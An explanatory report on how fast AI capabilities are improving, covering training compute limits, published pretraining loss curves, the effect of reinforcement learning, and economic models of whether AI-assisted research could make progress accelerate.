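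New chips also take years to reach full use. Nvidia announced its Rubin Ultra system for 2027, but Nesov estimates in *Vladimir Nesov's Shortform* that companies will complete only a fraction of the build-out in 2028 and most of it in 2029. Until then, companies without large supplies of Google's competing chips would struggle to serve models of the next size to all their users. Compute for the largest models may therefore grow in steps, with pauses between generations of hardware.

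Recent disclosures from Anthropic cast doubt on whether frontier models need ever larger training runs, the case in which these limits would matter most. Sam McCandlish, one of its founders, said in December 2026 that most Claude models released that year took less than 10^26 operations to train, and some far less. They include models that advanced the frontier. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that McCandlish attributed much of the recent gain in ability to better algorithms.

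The original GPT-4, from March 2023, probably took about 2 × 10^25 operations to train. Fourfold growth a year would have led to training runs of more than 10^27 operations by March 2026, over ten times McCandlish's upper limit. That limit includes reinforcement learning, as backslashN (2026) points out in *backslashN's Shortform*, so Anthropic has not simply moved the compute to a later stage of training. But McCandlish said "most" models, and Nesov notes in a reply to backslashN that the largest ones, Mythos and Fable, may have used more.

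Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief scientist, argues in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that total training compute has become a poor guide to a model's ability. Kaplan thinks a developer might stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10^26 operations in one run, though it would still need large amounts of compute for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. The logarithmic argument can account for this if "resources" means everything a company spends on research and training. But the argument then depends on how much progress research effort produces, so it no longer independently explains the straight line.

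### What pretraining loss shows

Companies train language models in two main stages. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token, a word or part of a word, across a vast body of text. In the second stage, companies use reinforcement learning and other methods to train the model to solve problems and behave as an assistant. Pretraining loss measures how well the model predicts text at the end of the first stage.

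Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains how loss is calculated using the sentence "I really like chocolate". Given the first three words, the model assigns a probability to "chocolate". The loss for that token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability, and the overall loss is the average across all tokens in the test text. A probability of 50% gives a loss of 0.69 and 25% gives 1.39, so a lower loss is better. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. A loss of 0.69 corresponds to a perplexity of 2, the uncertainty of a choice between two equally likely tokens.

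AI companies rarely publish these numbers. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), published on 22 November, is an exception. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, regards progress in prediction as the key to understanding advances in AI and wants companies to use this measure in shared safety standards. OpenAI tested 13 base models, from GPT-3.5 onwards, on a fixed set of its own code that it had kept out of training.

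The resulting curve steepens in early 2026. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two joined lines to it. Loss fell by 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after February 2026, about seven times as fast.

Raschka concludes that pretraining has not reached a plateau. The data, which came only days after the AI100 panel reported that scaling was in trouble, support that conclusion for 2026. But they do not refute the panel, because OpenAI did not publish how much compute each model used. Raschka would like to see the same chart with training compute on the horizontal axis. Without it, nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much of the fall came from larger runs and how much from better methods.

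Part of the shape could come from the measurement. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi (2026) sees little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which are almost three years apart. But he warns that OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If the new tokenizer produces longer tokens, each one is harder to predict, and the average loss rises even if the model is just as good. The change could have hidden some progress in 2024, but it would not explain the fall in 2026 unless OpenAI had changed tokenizers again. The philosopher Toby Ord also suspects a measurement artifact. OpenAI admits that its test set is small, though thezvi doubts that this accounts for the pattern.

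A less exciting explanation of the fall in loss is that OpenAI was catching up. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that the company failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then solved the problem. It could then apply two years of accumulated research at once and use the computing power that had built up. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described a model known as Spud, from about March 2026, in much the same terms. On this account, the old rate of 0.022 is unusually low because it includes the failed attempts, and the new rate is unusually high. From GPT-4o in May 2024 to an unreleased model in November 2026, loss fell by about 0.07 a year on average, less than half the recent pace. That would still be faster than the old rate, but it gives no reason to expect the 2026 rate to last.

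Anthropic's rate of improvement doubled, while OpenAI's rose sevenfold. Anthropic's figures come from Kaplan's reply to Pachocki, and 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) lists them by model. Loss fell from 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023 to 0.250 for Mythos Preview in April 2026, about 0.020 a year. It then fell to 0.225 by November for an unreleased model, about 0.043 a year. The two companies use different test data and units, so only the shapes of their curves are comparable.

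Kaplan also set the losses beside scores on the AECI, Anthropic's own version of the ECI, which includes its unreleased models.

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
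| Anthropic's unreleased model, November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

GPT-4o and o3 were almost equally good at predicting text, but o3 scored 22 points higher. GPT-4.5 predicted text better than o3 but scored 12 points lower. Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet had the same loss, yet their scores differed by more than 10 points. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) quotes Kaplan's conclusion that loss tends to set a lower bound on a model's capabilities but not an upper one. A flat loss curve is therefore poor evidence that AI progress as a whole has stalled. The frontier advanced quickly between GPT-4o and o3 even though OpenAI's loss barely changed.

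A steep fall in loss doesn't guarantee faster progress either. The ECI stayed on trend when OpenAI's loss began to fall faster. The table allows a rough comparison. From GPT-4o to GPT-4.5, loss fell by 0.028 and the AECI rose by 10 points. From o3 to GPT-6.2 Astra, loss fell five times as much, by 0.141, but the AECI rose by only 27 points, about half as many per unit of loss. Later falls in loss may raise the score less, or reinforcement learning may have contributed less to the rise from o3 to Astra than to the rise from GPT-4o to o3.

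### Was reinforcement learning a one-time boost?

The second possibility fits an argument that analysts have made since 2025. When companies began using reinforcement learning to train models to reason, it took only a small share of their training compute, so they could increase it very quickly without spending much more. They cannot keep doing this once it takes a large share.

Suppose pretraining uses 100 units of compute and reinforcement learning uses 1. A tenfold increase in reinforcement learning raises the total from 101 to 110, and another tenfold increase raises it to 200. Compute for reinforcement learning has then grown 100-fold, while the total has about doubled. A third tenfold increase takes the total to 1,100, more than five times the previous total. From then on, reinforcement learning can grow only about as fast as the company's total compute.

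If the returns to reinforcement learning are logarithmic, progress must slow at that point. OpenAI's *Introducing o3 and o4 mini* reports that large-scale reinforcement learning improves performance with more compute, following the same trend as pretraining, which gives some support to the premise. On the one-time-boost view, the speed-up moves the frontier ahead of its old path, and then progress returns to its old rate. If time horizons doubled every 3.5 months for two years and then went back to doubling every seven, they would end up about ten times as long as the old trend implied, putting companies two years ahead of it.

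The expected slowdown has not yet appeared. Reinforcement learning may have used nearly as much compute as pretraining as early as Grok 4, in July 2025, but neither METR's time horizons nor the ECI has returned to its earlier, slower trend. Either reinforcement learning had more room to grow than the argument assumed, or companies found other sources of improvement. The second explanation is plausible for OpenAI, whose loss data show that its pretraining began to improve rapidly in 2026, when the boost from reinforcement learning should have been fading.

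nostalgebraist (2024), in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running thread of comments, gives the argument a different form. A comment there from November 2026 compares the best ECI scores of individual companies. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Neither company sped up twice. The comment asks why Anthropic's change should not be the same boost from reinforcement learning, arriving a year later. Many people attribute it instead to AI agents that help with the company's research.

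This comparison explains how the frontier could look steady while its leader changed. In nostalgebraist's account, each company moved once from a roughly straight line to a steeper one and stayed there, so the increase in its yearly gain has lasted, unlike a temporary boost. But the data for single companies are sparse, and similar changes in slope do not establish a shared cause.

Reinforcement learning also matters for the claim that research is getting harder. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) attributes some of the recent speed-up to progress becoming easier to make, and names reinforcement learning as an example. A new method can temporarily raise the returns to research effort by making easy improvements possible. As researchers make these improvements, returns fall again until someone finds another method.

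Each method would then follow its own S-curve, and the total would keep rising as long as new curves began before the old ones flattened. It is hard to tell when a curve has finished. Ge and colleagues dated the inflection point of base models to November 2024, but OpenAI's base models improved fastest after February 2026. Pretraining had seemed to be near the top of its curve, but it became a major source of progress again with the same basic objective of predicting the next token.

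If this reading is right, the straight ECI line since 2024 is a sum of uneven contributions, with reinforcement learning strongest at first and pretraining recovering later. Its steadiness would be partly luck, and a gap in time between two contributions would show up as a slowdown even if neither had reached its limit. Lorica (2026) reports in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that Pachocki thinks another burst of breakthroughs could come as early as 2027, this time in training algorithms and with AI helping to discover them. Such a burst could keep the line straight, or bend it upward, even if training compute grew more slowly.

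## How diminishing returns to research shape the pace of progress

How fast AI improves depends on how much research effort goes in and on how quickly good ideas become harder to find. Economists study this relationship with an equation that Charles Jones introduced in 1995 to explain economic growth, and Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, apply it to AI. Let A be algorithmic efficiency, so that doubling A halves the training compute a model needs for a given ability. The equation is

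growth rate of A = c × R^λ × A^(−β),

where R is research effort and c is a constant that sets the units.

The exponent λ accounts for people who work at the same time repeating one another's work or being unable to divide up a problem. If λ is 1, doubling the effort doubles the speed. If λ is 0.5, doubling the speed takes four times the effort.

The exponent β (unrelated to the slope in METR's formula) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.5, a fourfold rise in efficiency halves the growth rate that the same effort produces. If β is 0, research never gets harder. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives two examples of easy gains that AI researchers could make only once: removing duplicate text from training data, and correcting the balance between a model's size and the amount of data it learns from.

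The examples below use an invented value of 0.5 for both exponents and hold training compute constant, so all progress comes from algorithms. As before, an index of ability gains 10 points for each tenfold rise in effective compute. (Cunningham and colleagues use a figure equivalent to about 15 points for the ECI.) Efficiency initially triples every year, which adds 4.8 points a year to the index.

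### Constant effort, growing effort and AI labour

If a laboratory's research effort never changes, the growth rate of its efficiency falls, because the term A^(−β) shrinks as efficiency rises. With these numbers, efficiency after t years is (1 + 0.55t)² times its starting value. The table compares this laboratory with one that triples its research effort every year.

| Year | Efficiency, constant effort | Points gained | Efficiency, effort tripling yearly | Points gained |
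|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.4 | 3.8 | 3 | 4.8 |
| 2 | 4.4 | 2.6 | 9 | 4.8 |
| 3 | 7.0 | 2.0 | 27 | 4.8 |
| 4 | 10.2 | 1.6 | 81 | 4.8 |
| 5 | 14.0 | 1.4 | 243 | 4.8 |

Under constant effort the index never reaches a ceiling. It goes on rising, but by less each year.

To see why growing effort gives a straight line, let effort grow at a steady rate n. Taking logarithms of the equation and then the rate of change gives

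yearly change in the log of A's growth rate = λn − β × (growth rate of A).

The growth rate of A falls when it is above (λ/β)n, because the right-hand side is then negative, and rises when it is below, so it settles at (λ/β)n. Efficiency then rises by the same percentage every year, and an index in logarithmic units rises in a straight line. The ratio λ/β, the usual measure of the returns to research effort, is the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of effort. In the example it is 1.

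So the standard model predicts a straight line on the index for a field where research gets harder and effort grows exponentially. To stay on that line, the laboratory must triple its effort every year, which means that after five years it needs 243 times its original effort. The pace also responds slowly to changes in the growth of effort. If the laboratory began to double its effort each year instead of tripling it, the pace would eventually fall from 4.8 points a year to 3.0, but after two years it would still be about 3.7.

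AI labour changes the equation because progress then supplies some of its own research effort. Suppose AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips, and effort grows in proportion to A^φ. If doubling efficiency lets a company run twice as many equally good AI researchers, φ is 1. Substituting this into the equation gives

growth rate of A = constant × A^(λφ − β).

Growth fades if λφ is less than β, stays constant if the two are equal, and speeds up, even without more people or chips, if λφ is greater than β. With λ and β both at 0.5, each doubling of efficiency takes 19% longer than the one before if φ is 0.5, and 16% less time if φ is 1.5.

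Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) illustrates the same contest with a toy model. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers are enough to double efficiency, so the same hardware can then run two AI researchers. If the next doubling needs 6 papers and the one after that 18, the three doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress keeps slowing. If the second doubling needs only 3 papers, it takes 1.5 months, and later doublings come faster still. Research gets harder in both cases, but progress slows only if the number of papers needed for each doubling grows faster than the number of AI researchers.

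*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) models full automation with φ equal to 1. On its central figures, each doubling takes about 76% as long as the last, and progress is ten times faster after about a year and a half. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the feedback from present-day AI is still too weak to sustain an acceleration by itself, though it is getting stronger.

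### What a straight line can hide

These cases seem to count against the claim that AI help is just enough to keep progress linear. If people's effort is constant, the index rises in a straight line only when λφ exactly equals β, which would be a remarkable coincidence. Forethought suggests it could happen if people put up barriers whenever progress felt too fast and removed them whenever it felt too slow, much as governments tightened and relaxed restrictions during the COVID pandemic.

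No such coincidence is necessary if human effort is growing too. Suppose human effort grows at rate n and AI multiplies it by A^φ. By the same reasoning as before, the growth rate of A settles at

λn / (β − λφ),

as long as λφ is less than β. AI help then makes the line steeper but leaves it straight. If human effort doubles every year and φ is about 0.37, the index gains 4.8 points a year, compared with 3.0 without AI. For a company that keeps hiring, a wide range of values for φ gives linear progress.

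The earlier example of 100 researchers showed that hiring, AI help, and research that never gets harder can each produce the same linear progress. The three cases differ in what happens if AI help stops improving. In the table, each laboratory gains 4.8 points a year, and research effort is staff multiplied by the uplift from AI.

| Laboratory | Yearly growth in staff | Yearly growth in uplift | Does research get harder? | Eventual pace if uplift stopped growing |
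|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring only | 3 times | none | yes | 4.8 points |
| AI only | none | 3 times | yes | falls towards zero |
| Hiring and AI | 2 times | 1.5 times | yes | 3.0 points |
| Neither | none | none | no | 4.8 points |

The AI-only laboratory also shows how much human research can slow down while total progress stays steady. After two years its uplift is 9. If it lost its AI tools at that point, its research effort would fall ninefold and its pace threefold, to 1.6 points a year. A laboratory of the same size that had never used AI would be progressing at 2.3 points a year, because it would have worse models but more easy ideas left to find. "Progress without AI" can therefore mean progress if the tools were taken away today or progress if they had never been used, and the first gives the lower figure.

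Telling the laboratories apart requires data on inputs. Cunningham and colleagues show that growth in research effort is an average of the growth in staff, compute for experiments and compute for running AI researchers, weighted by a company's spending on each. When progress is steady, dividing the growth of efficiency by this average gives λ/β. They found no public data on how much companies spend on running AI for research. That spending may be rising very quickly, since OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding AI had grown 100-fold in six months. If total effort is now growing much faster but efficiency is not, either returns are falling or the extra AI work contributes little.

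### Compute for experiments

The examples so far have treated research effort as labour alone, but it also includes compute for experiments. AI tools can multiply labour much faster than a company can install chips. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) examines whether labour can make up for a shortage of compute.

Their answer depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one input can replace another. Suppose labour and compute carry equal weight in determining effort, both start at 1, and AI raises labour to 100 while compute stays at 1. If σ is 2, effort rises to about 30, and more labour would raise it without limit. If σ is 0.5, effort rises to 1.98, and no amount of labour could raise it above 2.

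When σ is above 1, the condition for a self-sustaining acceleration is the same as in the simple model. When σ is below 1, research effort hits a ceiling, and progress on fixed hardware fades unless β is negative, meaning that ideas become easier to find over time. Whitfill and Wu consider a negative β implausible, because human research alone would then have been enough to set off an explosion.

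Whitfill and Wu estimated σ, the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour, from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages over that period, and the companies bought far more of it per employee. Measured with raw compute, σ is about 2.6, which means that compute and labour replace each other easily. But frontier models also grew enormously. If a useful experiment has to be nearly as large as a frontier training run, the price of one experiment rose faster than wages did. When Whitfill and Wu counted experiments instead of raw compute, they got a σ of about zero, which would make extra labour worthless without extra experiments. Better algorithms would not help either, because they improve the experiments and the frontier models in equal proportion.

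The pessimistic estimate rests on very weak data. Whitfill and Wu took one report of how OpenAI divided its compute in 2024 and assumed from it that every company had always used a third as much compute for research as for training. This amounts to assuming that the number of frontier-scale experiments never changed. Cunningham and colleagues cite a quite different estimate for the same year, in which OpenAI used 90% of its research and development compute for experiments and 10% for final training runs. Using the wrong ratio would have little effect on the pessimistic estimate if the true ratio had been stable, but nobody outside the companies knows whether it was.

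The estimate also fits poorly with the history of algorithmic progress. If the number of experiments had been constant and labour could not replace them, research effort could not have grown, and efficiency gains should have faded as in the constant-effort case. But Cunningham and colleagues describe the historical rate as smooth and steady. A σ of exactly zero is therefore hard to believe, although a value somewhat below 1 would still cap what AI labour can achieve.

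Whether compute becomes a bottleneck depends heavily on how well researchers can predict the behaviour of large models from small ones. Forethought points out that OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the compute. AI researchers could also catch bugs before an experiment starts, choose more informative tests and stop failing runs early. A one-time improvement of this kind would raise the limit that compute sets on progress, but to avoid a bottleneck, researchers would have to keep getting better at learning from small experiments. Chan and colleagues consider the evidence on this mixed.

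If compute turns out to be the bottleneck, AI help would speed up progress only until labour was no longer scarce. After that, the pace would depend on how fast companies add compute for experiments. Steady exponential growth in that compute would again produce a straight line, and further improvements in AI labour would hardly change its slope.

### Tasks that AI cannot yet do

Work that only people can do can also delay a research project. *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (Benjamin Jones, 2025; not the Jones of the growth equation) divides research into tasks that machines can do and tasks that still need humans. The slow tasks hold back the fast ones, as in Amdahl's law, a computer science rule for how much faster a whole system runs when only some of its parts speed up.

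In Jones's main example, a third of the research budget goes to machines. If those machines become infinitely productive at everything they already do, research speeds up only 2.25 times. The machine tasks no longer slow the work, which raises output by half, and the money spent on them moves to the human tasks, which raises it by half again. If infinitely productive AI also takes over a quarter of the human tasks, research can reach at most 4 times its original pace. If it takes over 90% of them, the limit is 225 times. Automating more kinds of work therefore matters much more than improving AI at the kinds it already handles.

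These figures depend on how strongly slow tasks hold back fast ones. Jones takes an estimate of this from a study of hundreds of scientific and technological fields, but that study was about differences between people, so the estimate may not apply to machines. Jones expects bottlenecks to matter less where thinking is nearly all of the work, as in pure mathematics or software design. AI research probably lies between those fields and laboratory science, since much of it is code but new ideas need expensive tests.

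Jones's multiples describe the initial change in pace, but the faster pace from a fixed boost doesn't last when ideas are getting harder to find. If AI raised everyone's output fourfold at the laboratory that triples its effort every year, but never improved again, the index would climb faster for a while and then return to its old slope, as in the one-time-boost argument about reinforcement learning. The laboratory would end up about 6 points, or 15 months of progress, ahead of where it would have been without AI. Progress would slow after the burst even though the laboratory was still tripling its effort every year and had lost none of its AI help.

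A lasting acceleration requires AI to keep taking over tasks. Tadepalli models this by letting the share of tasks that only humans can do shrink as AI improves. With bottlenecks as strong as in Jones's example, each halving of that share quadruples the most that research could achieve with unlimited AI labour. In practice, chips limit AI labour, and automating more tasks spreads the same chips more thinly, so the AI systems doing research must also need less compute. Progress on fixed hardware speeds up by itself only if automation and efficiency both improve fast enough, and faster improvement in one cannot make up for slow improvement in the other.

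Tadepalli then ran simulations over the plausible range of values. Progress became self-sustaining in 49% of them, and in 80% the efficiency of AI researchers improved too slowly relative to the range of tasks they could do. The model leaves out compute for experiments, so the true chance of self-sustaining progress may be lower. It does correct an odd feature of the basic equation, in which enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. Tadepalli points out that, under the basic equation, some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

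AI's uneven abilities could also make progress come in bursts, which Cunningham and colleagues call growth spurts. Suppose a training run uses half its compute on one process and half on another, and AI can improve only the second. Efficiency rises quickly as the second process needs less compute, but even if it eventually needs none, the whole run is only twice as efficient. Progress then stalls until AI learns to improve the first process. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, such as in making models run faster, and less in designing new architectures.

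### How much research can run at once

Even if AI could do every task, adding workers would not always speed up research. The exponent λ accounts for duplicated work but sets no maximum speed. With λ at 0.5, a laboratory can always go ten times faster by using a hundred times the effort, however fast it already is.

In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026), the head of economics at Epoch AI, argues that this cannot hold without limit. Trammell's example is a factory that makes robots. No number of engineers with today's tools could double its productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find, install and test improvements, probably several times over. In AI research, many experiments consist of calculations that must run in sequence, and more chips do not shorten the sequence. A million AI researchers must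 also avoid repeating each other's work, learn from each other's results and combine what they find.

At any given time, a laboratory can use only so much research effort. Better tools raise this limit, and Trammell considers three rates at which it could rise. If it rises at least as fast as the supply of AI researchers, the standard results hold. If it rises more slowly than the supply but faster than the technology itself, progress still accelerates, but later. If it rises just fast enough to support ordinary exponential growth, automation makes progress faster without making it accelerate indefinitely, which appears as a steeper straight line on a logarithmic index.

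AI researchers could start with a large advantage, because copies of a model share the same training and can exchange code and records without years of education. They also share the same blind spots, which makes duplicated work more likely. Nobody has good measurements of the point at which extra agents stop helping. Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents one well-defined problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and measuring how much they achieve in a fixed time. This would show the limit for that problem, and repeating the test with better coordination tools would show how quickly the limit can rise.

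### The time each round takes

AI research also improves in rounds. A company develops a better model, uses it for research and builds the next one from the results. Toby Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Forethought, 2026) calls the length of a round the generation time and argues that most growth models leave it out. Their equations let each small improvement speed up research immediately, but in practice the speedup has to wait until the company builds the next AI model or at least updates the current one.

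Suppose each round raises efficiency by 20%. With two rounds a year, efficiency grows 1.44-fold and the index gains 1.6 points. If AI help shortens the rounds until there are twelve a year, efficiency grows almost ninefold and the index gains 9.5 points. The index curves upward while the rounds shorten. Once they stop shortening, it rises in a straight line again, at the faster pace. If each round added a fixed amount of efficiency instead of a fixed percentage, efficiency would grow linearly and the index would gradually flatten.

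A minimum generation time prevents A from becoming infinite on a finite date, but progress could still accelerate because the gain from each round could keep growing. Ord thinks a plausible path begins with exponential growth at the speed of human research, accelerates as AI shortens the rounds, and becomes exponential again at machine speed. On this path, A eventually levels off as it approaches some limit on what AI can do, forming an S-curve overall.

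It is uncertain how short the rounds can get. Frontier training runs can take three months or more, according to Chan and colleagues. Forethought's 2025 report suggests that companies could use some of their efficiency gains to shorten training. A 30-fold gain, for instance, could cut a training run to a third of its length and leave a tenfold gain for building a better model. Companies can also improve a model without retraining it from scratch. Ord accepts that some rounds take only seconds, as when an AI agent rewrites the software that connects it to its tools, but he expects those gains to run out quickly if the model itself stays the same.

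The same measured acceleration could therefore come from rounds that are about to reach their minimum length or from rounds that can still become much shorter. Ord concludes that measurements over a limited period can provide evidence for or against an explosion but not conclusive proof. He proposes that governments consider requiring companies to report their generation times, especially for pretraining and reinforcement learning.

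## Estimates of how fast AI research is getting harder

The usual way to measure whether research is getting harder comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), in which the economists Nick Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb compared how fast technologies improve with how much research goes into them. Their best-known example is Moore's Law, the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years. Chips kept up this pace for decades, but according to *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth*, an essay from the US think tank EIG, the economists found that keeping it up takes 18 times as much research as it did in 1971. Each unit of research therefore produces about an eighteenth of the growth it did then. The economists found similar declines in a variety of industries.

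Research can get much harder and still have high returns. Over the roughly four decades of chip data, the number of transistors doubled about 20 times, while research effort doubled about four times. The ratio λ/β from the growth equation is therefore about 5 for chips. Forethought cites similar estimates of about 5 for AI chips and 7 for computing hardware overall. If chips had done all the chip research, and doubling the transistors had doubled the researchers, a ratio of 5 would have been more than enough for progress to accelerate by itself.

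### Applying the method to AI

For AI, the same calculation divides the growth of algorithmic efficiency by the growth of research effort, both measured on a logarithmic scale. If efficiency grows ninefold while effort triples, the ratio is 2, which means efficiency doubles twice each time effort doubles.

Cunningham and colleagues collect published estimates of both growth rates. Staff numbers at frontier companies grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025, and the world's stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year. Estimates of efficiency growth vary more widely. The table shows the ratio λ/β that each estimate implies.

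| Yearly growth in efficiency | What the estimate covers | Ratio if effort doubles yearly | Ratio if effort triples yearly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | Pretraining, small models | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 2.5 times | Pretraining, frontier models | 1.3 | 0.8 |
| 3 times | Pretraining | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| 3.5 times | All of training | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| 10 times | All of training | 3.3 | 2.1 |

Even the highest ratio, 3.3, means that AI research is getting harder. If it were not, steady growth in effort would have made efficiency grow faster every year, but the historical growth rate looks roughly constant. The evidence that research is getting harder is therefore fairly good, though how much harder is far less certain, since the estimates differ by a factor of eight.

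### Forethought's calibration

Forethought's March 2025 report examines what would happen if AI systems took over all AI research while the stock of chips stayed fixed. It measures how many times software quality doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles. When effort grows exponentially, the cumulative total grows at the same rate as the yearly amount, so this is the same as the ratio described earlier.

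The main evidence comes from image recognition between 2012 and 2022. Epoch AI measured effort by the number of researchers in the field and estimated a ratio of 1.4, with a 90% range from 0.8 to 2.4. Its central estimates for other fields were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.6 for how much data reinforcement learning needs, and 3.5 for programs that solve Boolean satisfiability problems, a type of logical puzzle. Forethought made a cruder calculation for algorithms of all kinds. The median type of algorithm became 28% more efficient each year on large problems, while the number of American programmers and computer science graduates grew by about 7% a year, which gives a ratio of about 4.

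Forethought then makes three adjustments. Training efficiency doesn't include later improvements, such as fine-tuning and methods that make a model run faster, and counting these might double the ratio. Counting new abilities that aren't reflected in efficiency figures might double it again, which gives a best guess of 1 to 4. But all the data come from years when researchers had more and more compute, and this probably caused some of the progress. For a fixed stock of chips, Forethought lowers its guess to between 0.5 and 2.

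That final range allows for either slowing or accelerating progress if AI does all the research. At a ratio of 0.5, each doubling of software quality takes twice as long as the one before, and at 2, each takes 71% as long. Forethought regards acceleration as "at least decently likely", and its unadjusted data suggest that software has improved faster than research effort has grown. But the adjustments are judgments rather than measurements, and each is large enough to move the ratio across 1, the threshold for acceleration.

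### The economists' feedback loop

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* asks a different question: whether AI already helps research enough for progress to sustain its own acceleration. Cunningham and colleagues break the feedback loop into three links and multiply their strengths:

(return to research effort) × (effect of efficiency on capability) × (effect of capability on research effort).

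If the product is above 1, progress accelerates even with a fixed number of people and a fixed amount of compute.

The first link is the ratio λ/β. Cunningham and colleagues set it at 1 because efficiency and effort have both roughly tripled each year. For the second link, they use the slope of the ECI against the logarithm of training compute and assume that a gain in efficiency works like an equal gain in compute. This gives 6.5, so one more ECI point takes about 17% more efficiency. They have almost no evidence on the third link, so they calculate how strong it would have to be and find that each extra ECI point would have to raise research effort by about 15%.

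They then compare this threshold with a rough estimate of the actual effect. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 ECI points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 together with its first coding agent. Studies at that time had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. In 2026, Anthropic's engineers estimated that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, which implies a strength of 0.56 for the whole loop. Reaching the threshold would have required about a twelvefold gain over those 16 points.

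Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. It also covers only the work of engineers, while research effort also includes compute for experiments, which AI help doesn't increase. Both problems make the loop look stronger than it is.

But an average over 16 points can hide a recent change. If the first ten points made researchers only 1.5 times as productive and the last six raised that to four times, each of the last six would have added about 18%, enough to pass the threshold. The paper predicts that the effect will grow, much as the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 did more for research than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. Two of its authors, in a note for METR, call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft.

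The loop could also be strong without showing up in general measures of progress, because it requires only the narrow abilities that help with AI research, such as optimising code against a clear target. Cunningham and colleagues point out that efficiency and these abilities could accelerate while broader abilities kept improving at the same rate, for example because data for other kinds of work remained scarce.

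### Naam's case that the loop is far too weak

Ramez Naam, a futurist and science fiction writer, uses the economists' model to reach a more pessimistic conclusion. *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (Naam, 2026) estimates that the loop would need to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, which would put its present strength at 0.1 to 0.2.

The economists' own figures produce the same range if we add the assumption that running AI takes up a tenth of research spending. Their paper describes a second way to estimate how much a better model adds to research, based on what companies spend on running AI. Older data suggest that a model one ECI point better is worth the same as 15 to 30% more compute for running the old one. Under the added assumption, each point increases total research effort by a tenth of that, or 1.5 to 3%. Multiplying by 6.5 gives a loop strength of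 0.10 to 0.20, which is five to ten times too weak.

This is a reconstruction, and other inputs could lead to the same range, but it shows that the answer depends on the share of research spending that goes to running AI. If that share were half, the strength would be between 0.5 and 1. No company has published its share, and it may be changing quickly. The 100-fold rise in internal coding AI at OpenAI implies that internal coding AI started at 1% or less of the company's research compute. A calculation that used the earlier figure would soon have been out of date.

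*Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence* (Naam, 2026) also relies on direct evidence of how little AI adds. It reports that token use per researcher at OpenAI rose 124-fold, while experiments per researcher rose only 1.6-fold. At that rate, each tenfold increase in tokens goes with about 25% more experiments.

The next table applies the economists' model to this figure and several others. It treats each figure as if it were the total gain in research effort over the same 16 ECI points, which is a strong simplification because the figures come from different groups and periods. The two survey figures are the ends of the range that technical workers reported to METR.

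| Gain in research effort | Basis | Strength of the loop | How many times too weak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 times | METR survey, low end | 0.14 | 7.3 |
| 1.6 times | OpenAI's experiments per researcher | 0.19 | 5.2 |
| 2 times | METR survey, high end | 0.28 | 3.6 |
| 4 times | Anthropic engineers' own estimate | 0.56 | 1.8 |
| 12 times | The threshold | 1 | – |

Naam and the economists therefore agree that the loop is currently too weak. Estimates of how far it falls short vary because measures of how much AI helps differ.

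A loop that is too weak to sustain itself can still speed up progress a lot. With some AI help, the steady growth rate is λn / (β − λφ). This equals the growth rate without AI multiplied by 1 / (1 − s), where s = λφ/β is the strength of the loop. With training compute held constant, a strength of 0.15 makes long-run progress about 18% faster, and a strength of 0.56 makes it more than twice as fast. In both cases the ECI would settle into a straight line. AI help would account for 10 to 20% of that line's slope on Naam's figures, and more than half on the economists' figure.

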